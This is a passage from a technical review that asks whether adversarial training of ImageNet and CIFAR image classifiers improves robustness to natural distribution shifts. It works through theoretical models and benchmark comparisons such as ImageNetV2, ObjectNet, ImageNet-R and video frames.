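| Against both, and their combination | 84% | 49% | 76% |

The network that resisted pixel attacks did slightly worse than the standard one under rotation and shift, and the network that resisted rotation and shift had no resistance to pixel attacks. Engstrom and colleagues had earlier called the two kinds of robustness "largely orthogonal". The last row shows that one network can have a good deal of both if its training covers both, so here the two are separate but not in conflict.

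Rotations chosen to cause errors are closer to everyday conditions than pixel attacks, but they are still synthetic, so these results illustrate the geometry and don't measure natural shift. Engstrom and colleagues found that even small random rotations and translations could lower accuracy by up to 30%. They also found that following the gradient, which works well for pixel attacks, often misses the worst rotation because the loss has many local maxima. So the search method used in adversarial training doesn't carry over to rotations either.

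### Average accuracy and the worst nearby point

Conversely, a model can be accurate on new data and still have an error right next to almost every input. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that can be worked by hand. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$ = 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

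With $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.06, which is small compared with its ordinary variation, the attacker can shift the mean of the average to $-0.03y$, and its sign is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy, since a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

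Tsipras and colleagues don't consider natural shift, but it is easy to add to their model. Suppose that a tenth of the weak features are pure noise in data from one new source, and that the strong feature is unrelated to the label in data from another.

| Classifier | Original data | Under attack | Some weak features fail | Strong feature fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
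| Uses the strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50% |

The averaging classifier works on both new data sources but fails completely under attack, because an attacker can move all the weak features in the wrong direction together. This is very unlikely to happen by chance with a new data source. The other classifier resists the attack but is no better than random guessing when its one feature stops working.

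More data of the same kind would not remove the weakness. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this setting any classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ when the attacker's budget is $2\eta$ or more. With $p$ = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate can't exceed 19% accuracy under attack. The result depends on the strong feature being imperfect. If it were always right, one classifier could have perfect standard and robust accuracy.

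The example shows that neither property guarantees the other, but it doesn't rule out the indirect benefits that the shared-cause arguments predict. The claim that the two are separate therefore has to rest on measurements. Taori and colleagues warn against treating that claim as a reason to abandon work on adversarial examples, which remain a security problem whether or not they are related to natural distribution shift.

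### How resisting attacks could increase reliance on the background

The claim that the two kinds of robustness conflict is stronger than the claim that they are separate, and it requires a mechanism. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, divide features into core features, which determine the correct answer, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it. They argue that using both can make a model harder to attack, because when a model relies on more features, an attacker may gain less by changing any one of them.

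They work this out for a linear model that predicts a number instead of a class. The inputs $X$ are Gaussian, and the true value is $Y = \langle X, \theta^{\mathrm{opt}}\rangle + W$, where $W$ is Gaussian noise and $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$ gives weight only to core features. A model with weights $\theta$ predicts $\langle X, \theta\rangle$. An attacker may add any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$ to the input, and the loss is the squared error after the attack.

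1. The attack moves the prediction by $\langle \delta, \theta\rangle$. The largest movement the budget allows is $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm, given by $\frac1p+\frac1q=1$.
2. The attacker always pushes the prediction away from the true value, so an error of size $|e|$ becomes $|e| + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q$.
3. Let $s$ be the root-mean-square error without an attack. The error is Gaussian with mean zero, so its average size is $c_1 s$, with $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$.
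4. Squaring the error from step 2 and averaging gives $s^2 + 2c_1 s\,\epsilon\|\theta\|_q + \epsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$. With $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$, this is

$$L(\theta) = c_2 s^2 + \left(c_1 s + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2.$$

Ordinary training minimises $s$ alone and arrives at $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$. Adversarial training also has to keep the dual norm of the weights small. This norm is the L2 norm for an L2 attack and the sum of the weights' absolute values for an L-infinity attack.

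An example with two features shows the difference. Both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The true weights are (1, 0), the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and $\epsilon$ = 0.5. A model with the true weights has $s$ = 0.1. A model with weights (0.5, 0.5) has $s^2 = 0.25 + 0.25 - 2(0.25)(0.9) + 0.01 = 0.06$, so $s$ is about 0.245.

| Weights | Loss under L2 attack | Loss under L-infinity attack | Squared error, no attack, correlation 0.9 | Squared error, no attack, correlation 0 |
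|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.323 | 0.505 | 0.06 | 0.51 |

Spreading the weight does better under the L2 attack, because the L2 norm of the weights falls from 1 to 0.707, which more than offsets the larger error. It does worse under the L-infinity attack, because the weights still add up to 1 and nothing offsets the extra error. If the correlation disappears in new data, the spread model's mean squared error is 51 times that of the core-only model.

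Equal weights are a convenient illustration, but training would not produce them. Under the L2 attack, core-only weights of (0.93, 0) do slightly better than (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of 0.322. The best weights are about (0.69, 0.25), with a loss of 0.264, so a fully trained model would use the spurious feature. Without the correlation, that model's squared error would be about 0.17, compared with 0.015 for the core-only weights.

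The penalty for putting a small weight on the spurious feature differs between L2 and L-infinity attacks. Starting from weights of (0.93, 0), a small second weight $b$ reduces the error and barely changes the L2 norm, $\sqrt{0.93^2+b^2}$, which determines the penalty under an L2 attack. Under an L-infinity attack, the penalty depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which grows by the full size of $b$. The same amount of weight would reduce the error more on the core feature, so the spurious feature gets none.

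The scale of the features can reverse this. If the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a weight of 0.167 has the same effect as 0.5 did before. The weights (0.5, 0.167) then make the same predictions as the spread model above, but their L-infinity loss is only 0.301, lower than that of any core-only model. An attacker who can move each feature by a fixed amount does less damage to a feature with a large range. This is a plausible worry for photographs, since a lawn or an expanse of water fills much of the picture and differs strongly from other backgrounds.

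Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. The share of squared weight on the spurious features grew with the attack budget under L1 and L2 attacks, but under L-infinity attacks it grew only when they scaled those features up. When they then disturbed the correlations at random, a model that used all the features was consistently more vulnerable than one restricted to the core features.

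They acknowledge that their theory assumes core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which suits backgrounds better than features such as an overall colour cast. The theory also describes the loss that adversarial training aims to minimise on unlimited data, rather than what a network learns from a finite set of images.

### Twenty trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by comparing twenty adversarially trained ImageNet models with standard models on five benchmarks. The adversarially trained models were ResNets of two sizes, each trained against either L2 or L-infinity attacks at one of five budgets. The standard models were ResNets of the same two sizes.

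| Benchmark | Measure | Ten L2-trained models | Ten L-infinity-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Accuracy lost when objects move from backgrounds typical of their class to random ones | 9 lost more than standard models | 5 lost more |
| Waterbirds | Accuracy lost when land birds appear over water and water birds over land | 10 lost more | 6 lost more |
| RIVAL10 | Sensitivity to noise on the object, relative to noise on the background | Lower | Lower |
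| Salient ImageNet-1M | The same comparison for core and other regions, with all 1,000 classes | Lower | No similar fall |
| ObjectNet | Accuracy as a fraction of ImageNet accuracy | Lower | Lower |

The effects were biggest at the largest perturbation budgets. On ImageNet-9, random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 by a relative 9.7%, and that of the version trained with an L2 budget of 5 by a relative 18.9%.

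Lower accuracy, whatever its cause, could explain some of the increase. The L2-trained network is only 56.1% accurate on ordinary ImageNet, against 75.8% for the standard one, and *Corner Cases*, a 2025 paper on how object size and position affect ImageNet models, cites earlier work concluding that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. A standard model with about 56% accuracy would have been a fairer comparison.

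The ObjectNet result has the same problem, more severely. Moayeri and colleagues tried to control for accuracy by dividing each model's ObjectNet score by its ImageNet score. But this kind of ratio is also lower for less accurate ordinary models. On ImageNetV2, the formula of Recht and colleagues gives a ratio of 84% for a model with 75.8% ImageNet accuracy and only 75% for one with 56.1%. A lower ratio is therefore compatible with zero effective robustness. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, which alter how the object itself looks, so even a real deficit there might not come from backgrounds.

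The comparison between the two norms is more persuasive. The L2-trained models depend more on backgrounds than the L-infinity-trained models, as the theory predicts. Lost accuracy can't easily explain this difference, because the two groups have similar ImageNet accuracy at each of the five steps (56.1% for L2 and 54.5% for L-infinity in the ResNet-50s with the largest budgets). The L-infinity-trained models' results, five out of ten on ImageNet-9 and six out of ten on Waterbirds, are close to chance.

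Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests on 21 more models with six other architectures and found broadly the same pattern. In some cases, though, L-infinity training seemed to make models rely less on spurious features than a standard model does. Their theory allows such training to ignore a spurious feature but doesn't explain why reliance would fall, and they left that question open.

The corruption results fit the conflict claim better than a general loss of robustness would have. On ImageNet-C, where noise and blur damage object and background alike, the ratio of shifted to standard accuracy stayed roughly constant across the models. The comparison covered noise, blur and digital corruptions but left out simulated weather, which includes fog. Yi and colleagues had found that L-infinity training greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 under fog.

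Moayeri and colleagues tested whether the cause can also run the other way, with reliance on a spurious cue making networks more robust to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that five classes were usually reddish and the other five usually greenish, then trained networks on them with standard training. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, provided that the test pictures kept the same tints. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain on unattacked pictures. The tint changes a colour channel by about 64/255, far more than an attack limited to 8/255 can undo. A network that relies on the tint therefore becomes more resistant to attack, but would presumably lose accuracy if the tints were swapped.

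This fits poorly with the view that adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious features. It doesn't refute the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, because the faint patterns they found and a strong tint can both help predict the class. Moayeri and colleagues say the two kinds of spurious feature may be distinct. An attacker can erase the faint patterns but not the tint, so adversarial training would make a model rely less on the patterns and more on the tint.

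### When attacks during training help instead

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that the conflict depends on the data, and that L-infinity perturbations can reduce reliance on a spurious feature. They study classification with two features. The core feature always follows the class, with some noise. The spurious feature agrees with the class in a fraction $\zeta$ of the training examples and has the opposite sign in the rest. Each feature has a separability, $m_1$ for the core feature and $m_2$ for the spurious one, which is large when the feature's two clusters of values lie far apart relative to the noise.

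Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model does, so Wang and colleagues replace it with two stages. They fit a linear classifier to clean data and use it to perturb every training example once, then fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They compare the two classifiers on a balanced test set, where the spurious feature agrees with the class only half the time.

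When the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core feature ($m_2 > m_1$) and the correlation is severe, both L2 and L-infinity perturbations can make the second classifier worse, which agrees with Moayeri and colleagues. But L-infinity perturbations can improve it when the correlation is moderate, for a wide range of separabilities, or when the correlation is severe and the core feature is easier to separate ($m_1 > m_2$).

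The following cases, calculated from their model, show both outcomes. Each feature has a noise variance of 1 and a separability equal to the square of its mean. The L-infinity perturbation has size 0.1.

| Core mean | Spurious mean | Spurious feature agrees with class | Balanced accuracy, clean training | Balanced accuracy, perturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 83.1% | 83.4% |
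| 1 | 1 | 95% | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 95% | 89.3% | 89.5% |

An L-infinity perturbation shifts both features towards the wrong class by the same amount. A feature with a weak average link to the class loses a larger share of its usefulness, and a spurious feature that is right only 70% of the time has a weak link. At 95% this effect is smaller. When the features are also equally separable, it is outweighed because the perturbation makes the core feature less decisive, so the classifier relies more on the spurious one. All three changes are only a few tenths of a point, whereas raising $\zeta$ from 70% to 95% causes a drop of more than eight points. *Corner Cases* likewise cites a finding that reliance on spurious features depends more on the training data than on the training method.

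The two theories also differ in how much ordinary training relies on the spurious feature. In the regression model of Moayeri and colleagues, ordinary training puts no weight on it, so adversarial training can only keep that weight at zero or increase it. In the classification model of Wang and colleagues, ordinary training already uses the spurious feature because the core feature is noisy, so adversarial training can reduce that use. Real image classifiers are more like the second model, since standard networks do use backgrounds. This might explain why L-infinity training appeared to lower background reliance in some networks, though nobody has tested that explanation on them.

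Wang and colleagues checked their predictions only on two-dimensional synthetic data. Perturbing the data afresh at every training step gave results that matched those of the two-stage version. They did not test photographs, because they had no good way to measure or adjust how separable an object and its background are for a deep network. Without such a measurement, no one can use the theory to predict whether L-infinity training will help or harm a particular image classifier.

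## Do adversarially trained models do better on newly collected photographs?

If attacks exploit the same features that fail in new photographs, adversarially trained models should have clearly positive effective robustness on such photographs. In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale than anyone had before. Three of their test sets contain ordinary still photographs collected separately from ImageNet's: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Adversarially trained models showed little or no positive effective robustness on these three sets, and results for larger networks have been similar.

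### The comparison of 204 models

Taori and colleagues gathered 204 trained ImageNet models and ran them in 213 test settings, most of them image corruptions at different severities. This produced about a billion predictions, roughly 100 times as many as earlier comparisons. They sorted the models into three groups:

- 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000-class training set with no special concern for robustness. They range from AlexNet to the much newer EfficientNets.
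- 86 robust models, whose makers had tried to improve robustness through adversarial training, special data augmentation or a changed architecture.
- 30 models trained on far more data, such as a billion Instagram pictures or JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million.

These numbers add up to 194, although the paper's full list has 204 entries. The "robust" group is much broader than its name may suggest. Only 13 of the listed models used adversarial training itself, and nine more used a variant called AdvProp.

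Taori and colleagues tested every model against four PGD attacks, two with L-infinity budgets (0.5/255 and 2/255) and two with L2 budgets (0.1 and 0.5). The step size was 3% of the budget for L-infinity and 10% for L2. Even the larger L2 budget is small. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture, it changes each colour value by a third of a unit on the 0 to 255 scale. To save computing time, they attacked most models on only a tenth of the test pictures, drawn evenly from all classes.

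For each natural test set, they then fitted the logit line to the standard models alone. The fit is almost perfect for ImageNetV2 ($r^2$ = 1.00) and good for ObjectNet ($r^2$ = 0.95). ImageNet-A needs a line with two segments that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.

### Small numbers on ImageNetV2

Four of the models show the pattern. The last column is the average accuracy over the four attacks, so it is higher than accuracy under the strongest attack.

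| Model | Standard accuracy | $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 | Average accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.13% | −0.77 | 21.24% |
| ResNet-50, trained against L-infinity 4/255 | 62.42% | +0.53 | about 60% |
| ResNet-50, trained against L-infinity 8/255 | 47.91% | +1.35 | 46.97% |
| ResNeXt-101 with feature denoising, adversarially trained | 68.33% | −0.11 | 41.4% |

The 4/255 model is almost three times as accurate under attack as the ordinary ResNet-50. On ImageNetV2 it scores half a point more than the line predicts for a model with its standard accuracy. The ResNeXt-101, which also has blocks that filter noise out of its internal representations, is twice as accurate under attack as the ordinary ResNet-50 and falls almost exactly on the line.

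Two of the adversarially trained models have a positive $\rho$, but the values are too small to count as effective robustness. A $\rho$ of +0.53 is well within ImageNetV2's sampling error of about one point. It also removes only a twenty-fifth of the drop of about 13 points that the line predicts for a model with 62.4% accuracy.

Ordinary models scatter around the line by similar amounts. In the same table, they range from −0.87 (a wide ResNet-101) to +1.01 (GoogLeNet). Four separately trained ordinary ResNet-50s range from −0.77 to +0.31, a difference of more than a point. The ResNet-50 in the table above is the lowest of the four. The 4/255 model is 1.3 points from it, but only 0.2 points from the highest.

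The 8/255 model's $\rho$ of +1.35 is harder to dismiss, because it is outside both the sampling error and the range of the standard models. But the model is not the most accurate on either test, and its standard accuracy of 47.9% is well below that of AlexNet (56.5%), the weakest standard model in the table. The line is less reliable at such low accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on blurred pictures, with a standard accuracy of 31.9%, has almost the same $\rho$ (+1.3) but very little resistance to attack. Both values may therefore be due to something about very inaccurate models rather than to adversarial training.

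The gain is even smaller when averaged over more models. Twelve adversarially trained models in the table have a mean $\rho$ of +0.17, and $\rho$ is positive for six of them and negative for the other six.

AdvProp doesn't lower standard accuracy, so it allows a cleaner comparison. It trains a network on adversarial and clean pictures together, using separate normalisation statistics for each. The table contains seven pairs of EfficientNets, from B1 to B7, that share an architecture and an augmentation scheme and differ in whether they use AdvProp. In the B6 pair, the network trained with AdvProp has a standard accuracy of 84.8% instead of 84.1%, an average accuracy under PGD of 50.7% instead of 34.3%, and a $\rho$ of +0.75 instead of +0.14. Over all seven pairs, though, $\rho$ rises in five and falls in two, and the average gain is 0.14 points. In the six pairs with attack results, accuracy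 under PGD is 15 to 19 points higher with AdvProp. So the accuracy lost in ordinary adversarial training doesn't fully explain the missing benefit on ImageNetV2.

### The correlations on all three sets

Taori and colleagues also calculated each model's effective robustness under attack, using accuracy under PGD in place of accuracy on new photographs. They then correlated this with effective robustness on the natural sets, leaving out the standard models. In their appendix table, the correlations are −0.04 for ImageNetV2 (−0.05 in the main text), −0.19 for ObjectNet and −0.12 for ImageNet-A. Even the strongest accounts for less than 4% of the variation between models.

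I would not lean too heavily on these coefficients.

They pool adversarially trained models with models trained on more data, which tend to have a slightly positive $\rho$ and little resistance to attack. For example, a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures has a $\rho$ of +1.59 on ImageNetV2 and an average accuracy under PGD of 30%. Mixing the two groups would push the correlation below zero even if adversarial training had no effect on new photographs. The positions of the adversarially trained models near the line are better evidence than the correlation.

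In the published NeurIPS reviews of Taori and colleagues, one reviewer questioned the use of ImageNetV2 as the main example. The reviewer thought that most of its accuracy drop came from subtle effects of how the pictures were selected, and preferred ObjectNet. After reading the experiment on human accuracy, the reviewer softened the claim about selection but still preferred ObjectNet. The choice makes little difference to the findings on adversarial training, which doesn't produce a consistent gain on ObjectNet either. Among the ResNet-50 variants, only models trained on more data had consistently positive effective and relative robustness across the natural test sets of newly collected images.

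ImageNet-A is a poor test for most of these models. Adversarial training usually pushes a ResNet's standard accuracy below that of ResNet-50, and models in that range score close to chance on ImageNet-A, so any benefit or harm from the training is almost invisible. A fair test needs adversarially trained networks with higher standard accuracy.

### What more training data achieves

Training on more data was the only intervention in the comparison that helped on several natural shifts, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had the largest $\rho$, +2.1. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached about +1.5. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), the most accurate model at 88.3%, used 300 million extra pictures and had a $\rho$ of +1.1, so its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6.

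These values are only slightly larger than the 8/255 model's +1.35, but they are more convincing. They come from accurate models, in a range where the line is fitted to many standard models, and they appear in several networks trained on the same data. These networks also have higher accuracy on the new photographs, while the 8/255 model is far less accurate there than an ordinary ResNet-50.

But more data doesn't always help. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million pictures as NoisyStudent has a $\rho$ of −0.23. Five networks from the Big Transfer family, pre-trained on the full ImageNet collection of 21,841 classes, have values from −0.31 to −1.35. An older Inception network trained on that same collection, however, has a $\rho$ of +1.78.

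To find out why extra training pictures helped, Taori and colleagues trained models on smaller versions of ImageNet. They cut the number of pictures by factors of 2 to 32 and, separately, the number of classes to 500, 250 and 125. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. Either the variety and quality of the extra pictures matter more than their number, or the benefit only begins with sets larger than ImageNet. The experiment can't show which, because every training set in it was a sample of ImageNet.

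Later work also found limits to the benefit of more training data. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, compared the share of ImageNet accuracy that models keep on a range of natural shifts. Among models not trained on image-text pairs, training on at least 300 million pictures helped, but adding more brought little further gain. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on noise, masks, altered objects, corruptions and renditions. Ten times as much data lowered the failure rate by 3.2% on average, against 13.4% for a model ten times as large, and some models trained on carefully curated pictures beat others trained on much more data. Zimmerli calls these tests "attacks", but they include neither gradient-based attacks like PGD nor any of the three photograph sets.

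In his 2021 talk *Deep Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the 204-model comparison, concluded from it that people who want robustness should train on more data or on the shift they care about. Adversarial training uses one such shift, the Lp-bounded attack, which may be why its benefits extend little beyond that attack.

### The RobustBench models

RobustBench reports a result that at first seems to contradict this evidence. Among the robust CIFAR-10 models in its public collection, those with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher ordinary accuracy on two natural shifts. These were CIFAR-10.1, a new test set collected by imitating the original process, and CINIC-10, which draws its pictures from a different source.

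But Croce and colleagues did not adjust for standard accuracy, and they note that it often improves along with robust accuracy. For example, the top model in their ranking at the time had a standard accuracy of 92.2% and a robust accuracy of 66.6%, while the third, trained without extra real pictures, had 88.5% and 64.6%. Even if accuracy on new pictures depended on standard accuracy exactly as it does for ordinary models, the first model would do better on new pictures. We would therefore expect a positive correlation between robust accuracy and accuracy on new pictures among robust models if better adversarial training recipes simply lose less standard accuracy.

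This explains how Croce and colleagues could say their conclusions agreed qualitatively with those of the ImageNet comparison. The two analyses address different questions. Someone choosing between two adversarially trained models can reasonably expect the higher-ranked one to do better on new photographs too, but it may not do better than an ordinary model. All the highly robust models in the collection were noticeably less accurate on clean pictures than ordinary ones.

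### Larger networks

The adversarially trained models in the 2020 comparison were mostly ResNets, with standard accuracies below 70%. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested much stronger models. These models included ConvNeXts, which are modernised convolutional networks, and three kinds of vision transformer (ViT, Swin and XCiT), which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. The largest have nearly 190 million parameters, about eight times as many as a ResNet-50. The researchers took the XCiT models from RobustBench and used an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for the adversarial training they did themselves.

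Liu and colleagues did not report effective robustness, but it can be estimated from the raw accuracies they reported. The predictions in brackets below come from straight lines fitted to the logit-transformed accuracies of the 24 networks in their study that were trained normally on ImageNet alone. Robust accuracy is accuracy on 1,000 images under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Adversarially trained network | ImageNet | Robust accuracy | ImageNetV2 (predicted) | ObjectNet (predicted) | ImageNet-A |
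|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 78.7% | 62.3% | 66.9% (66.8%) | 18.2% (18.5%) | 18.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.1% | 60.1% | 66.2% (66.1%) | 17.7% (17.9%) | 14.1% |
| Swin-B | 76.8% | 57.3% | 64.5% (64.5%) | 15.5% (16.5%) | 13.1% |
| XCiT-L | 75.1% | 49.6% | 62.7% (62.6%) | 13.4% (14.9%) | 8.8% |
| ViT-B | 73.4% | 49.7% | 60.4% (60.6%) | 12.7% (13.5%) | 8.9% |

On ImageNetV2, all 11 adversarially trained ConvNeXts and transformers in the study are within about 0.3 points of the line, although the best of them resist strong attacks on more than 60% of pictures. An ordinary ResNet-152 with 78.2% standard accuracy gets 66.9% on ImageNetV2, the same as the adversarially trained Swin-L.

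The estimates also agree with the earlier comparison on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that probably appears in both. This model, with 62.9% standard accuracy, scores +0.6 here, close to the earlier +0.53 for the 4/255 model. The results disagree on a ResNet-152 with feature denoising, which falls about three points below the line here, whereas Taori and colleagues measured +0.38 for what seems to be the same network. Differences in how the two groups prepared the images might explain this.

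On ObjectNet, the 11 networks average about half a point below the line, ranging from −1.5 to +0.3. Moayeri and colleagues would predict a drop, since ObjectNet breaks the usual link between objects and backgrounds. But this is weak evidence for a conflict, because ordinary networks vary much more. An ordinary ViT-L is nearly four points below the line, and an ordinary ResNet-50 is more than two points above it. The result also supports the doubt about dividing ObjectNet accuracy by ImageNet accuracy, as Moayeri and colleagues did. For ConvNeXt-L, this ratio is 32% after ordinary training and 23% after adversarial training, but the line also predicts 23% for an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy as the adversarially trained one.

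On ImageNet-A, the adversarially trained Swin-L scores 18.1%, while the ordinary ResNet-152 of similar standard accuracy scores 6.4%. However, ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and other ResNets probably share many of its mistakes. Ordinary transformers also do better than ResNets on it. An ordinary ViT-B with 75.8% standard accuracy scores 11.4%, slightly more than the 10.6% of an adversarially trained Swin-S with the same standard accuracy. The study has no ordinary transformer with standard accuracy near 78%, but interpolating between those on either side gives 15 to 17% for networks as accurate as the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. ConvNeXt-L scores a little below that range and Swin-L a little above it.

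Liu and colleagues concluded that there is a trade-off, with adversarial training making natural robustness worse on most test sets. They are right about relative robustness. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L scores lower than its ordinary version, by 8.0 points on ImageNetV2, 9.4 on ObjectNet and 27.2 on ImageNet-A. They regard ViT as an exception because adversarial training raised its average over ten test sets, and they suggest that the attacks acted as extra data augmentation. But that gain comes from stylised, sketched and corrupted pictures. On the three photograph sets, the adversarially trained ViT-B is still 0.5 to 2.5 points worse than the ordinary one.

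Like adversarial training, pre-training on the larger ImageNet collection has no effect on $\rho$, but it raises accuracy instead of lowering it. ConvNeXt-L improves from 84.3% to 86.6% on ImageNet and from 74.2% to 77.1% on ImageNetV2, which is again what the line predicts.

More recent studies have mostly used other tests. *ObjectCompose* (2024) replaced the backgrounds of existing ImageNet pictures, found that adversarially trained ResNets lost a good deal of accuracy, and concluded that their robustness does not transfer to other shifts. This is only modest evidence about new photographs, because the pictures were edited and the conclusion rests on raw accuracy. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) used adversarial training from the start of CLIP's training on image-text pairs, instead of briefly at the end, and reported that the model kept its strong zero-shot performance. If adversarial training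 on that scale reduces standard accuracy only a little, it should also reduce accuracy on new photographs only a little. To show a benefit, such a model would have to do better on new photographs than a CLIP model with the same standard accuracy that was trained on the same data without attacks.

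## Which shifts adversarial training does help with

Adversarially trained models are close to the trend line on new photographs, but well above it on neighbouring video frames and on drawings, paintings and other renditions. In many of these cases, the gain is smaller than the accuracy the model loses through adversarial training, so effective robustness ($\rho$) is positive while relative robustness ($\tau$) is negative.

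### Neighbouring video frames

For the two video test sets, Taori and colleagues used accuracy on the anchor frames as the standard score and accuracy on the worst frame in each neighbourhood as the shifted score. Here $\rho$ therefore measures how well a model stays correct when the picture changes slightly.

| Adversarially trained models | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Average $\rho$, all architectures | +6.7 | +4.9 |
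| Average $\rho$, ResNet-50 variants | +4.3 | +3.9 |
| Average $\tau$, ResNet-50 variants | −8.5 | −0.7 |

These values of $\rho$ are far larger than the roughly half a point on ImageNetV2, and they are averages over many models. They also fit the argument from small Wasserstein shifts, because neighbouring frames come closest to meeting its premise.

The negative $\tau$ comes from lost accuracy on the anchor frames. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the trend line, that loss alone lowers $\tau$ by about 12.8 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust (8.5 + 4.3) and 4.6 on YTBB-Robust. Greater consistency offsets a third of the first drop and most of the second. The ordinary ResNet-50 is still usually the better choice for video, although a few adversarially trained versions do better on YTBB-Robust. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which relied on extra data instead of adversarial training, has a $\rho$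 of +2.4 and +7.4 on the two sets and is also very accurate.

Across the non-standard models, effective robustness under attack correlates with effective robustness on video frames at 0.84 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.70 for YTBB-Robust, compared with −0.04 for ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues trace the relationship to the adversarially trained models, so the 0.84 mostly reflects the positive $\rho$ and adds little independent evidence. The relationship is also not specific to attacks, since robustness to JPEG compression correlates with robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust at 0.80.

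The anchor frames can also serve as a separate test set, with ordinary ImageNet accuracy as the standard score. This is closer to a test on new photographs. Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s have a $\rho$ of +6.4 on the YTBB-Robust anchors, but the trend line fits badly there ($r^2$ = 0.83), partly because the video categories match ImageNet's poorly. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed pictures has a $\rho$ of +5.4 and a $\tau$ of +6.3, whereas most of the adversarially trained models have a negative $\tau$. Compression in the videos might explain the gains from both kinds of training, though nobody has checked.

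### Renditions and sketches

Adversarial training appears to help with drawings, which keep an object's outline but lose most of its photographic texture. In the comparison by Taori and colleagues, one network trained against PGD reached a $\rho$ of +22.7 and a $\tau$ of +5.7 on ImageNet-R, so it was more accurate there than its ordinary counterpart. The network also has feature-denoising blocks, which may have contributed to the gain. However, three networks from the same source have similar results, well above the line on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and the list of models labels one of them a "baseline". If that one lacks the blocks, as the label suggests, adversarial training alone is enough for most of the gain.

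AdvProp keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked pictures and uses only the clean statistics at test time. It gives a smaller benefit, but without the usual loss of accuracy on clean pictures. An AdvProp model scored 57.8% on ImageNet-R, the best result for any model without extra training data, with a $\rho$ of +7.5. Some models trained on more data did better still, with a $\rho$ of up to +29.1, but their training pictures may have included renditions, which ImageNet's collectors tried to exclude.

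Hendrycks and colleagues, who built ImageNet-R, reported what looks like the opposite result. Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 raised a ResNet-50's error on renditions from 63.9% to 68.6%. In terms of accuracy:

| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 |
| Adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 |

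A model can narrow the gap simply by getting worse on photographs, so the narrower gap doesn't prove much by itself. The better comparison is with an ordinary model that is 74.9% accurate on the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues give results for five plain ResNets and ResNeXts, and a line through the logits of their accuracies predicts that such a model would score about 11% on ImageNet-R. The adversarially trained network scores 31.4%, which would give it a $\rho$ of about +20, close to the +22.7 in the other comparison. This is a long extrapolation, because the five networks only span 92.1% to 93.8%, but a line half as steep would still predict only about 23%.

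So the two reports are probably consistent about effective robustness, but the networks they tested lost different amounts of standard accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network trained with a fast version of adversarial training. It was 53.8% accurate on the full ImageNet test, 22 points below the ordinary ResNet-50. The three networks above the line in the other comparison score between 62% and 68%. A gain of 20 points on renditions can make up for a moderate loss of accuracy but not a severe one.

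Even on renditions, resistance to attack is a poor predictor of which model will do well. Across the whole collection, its correlation with effective robustness on ImageNet-R is 0.30.

### Image corruptions and the size of the budget

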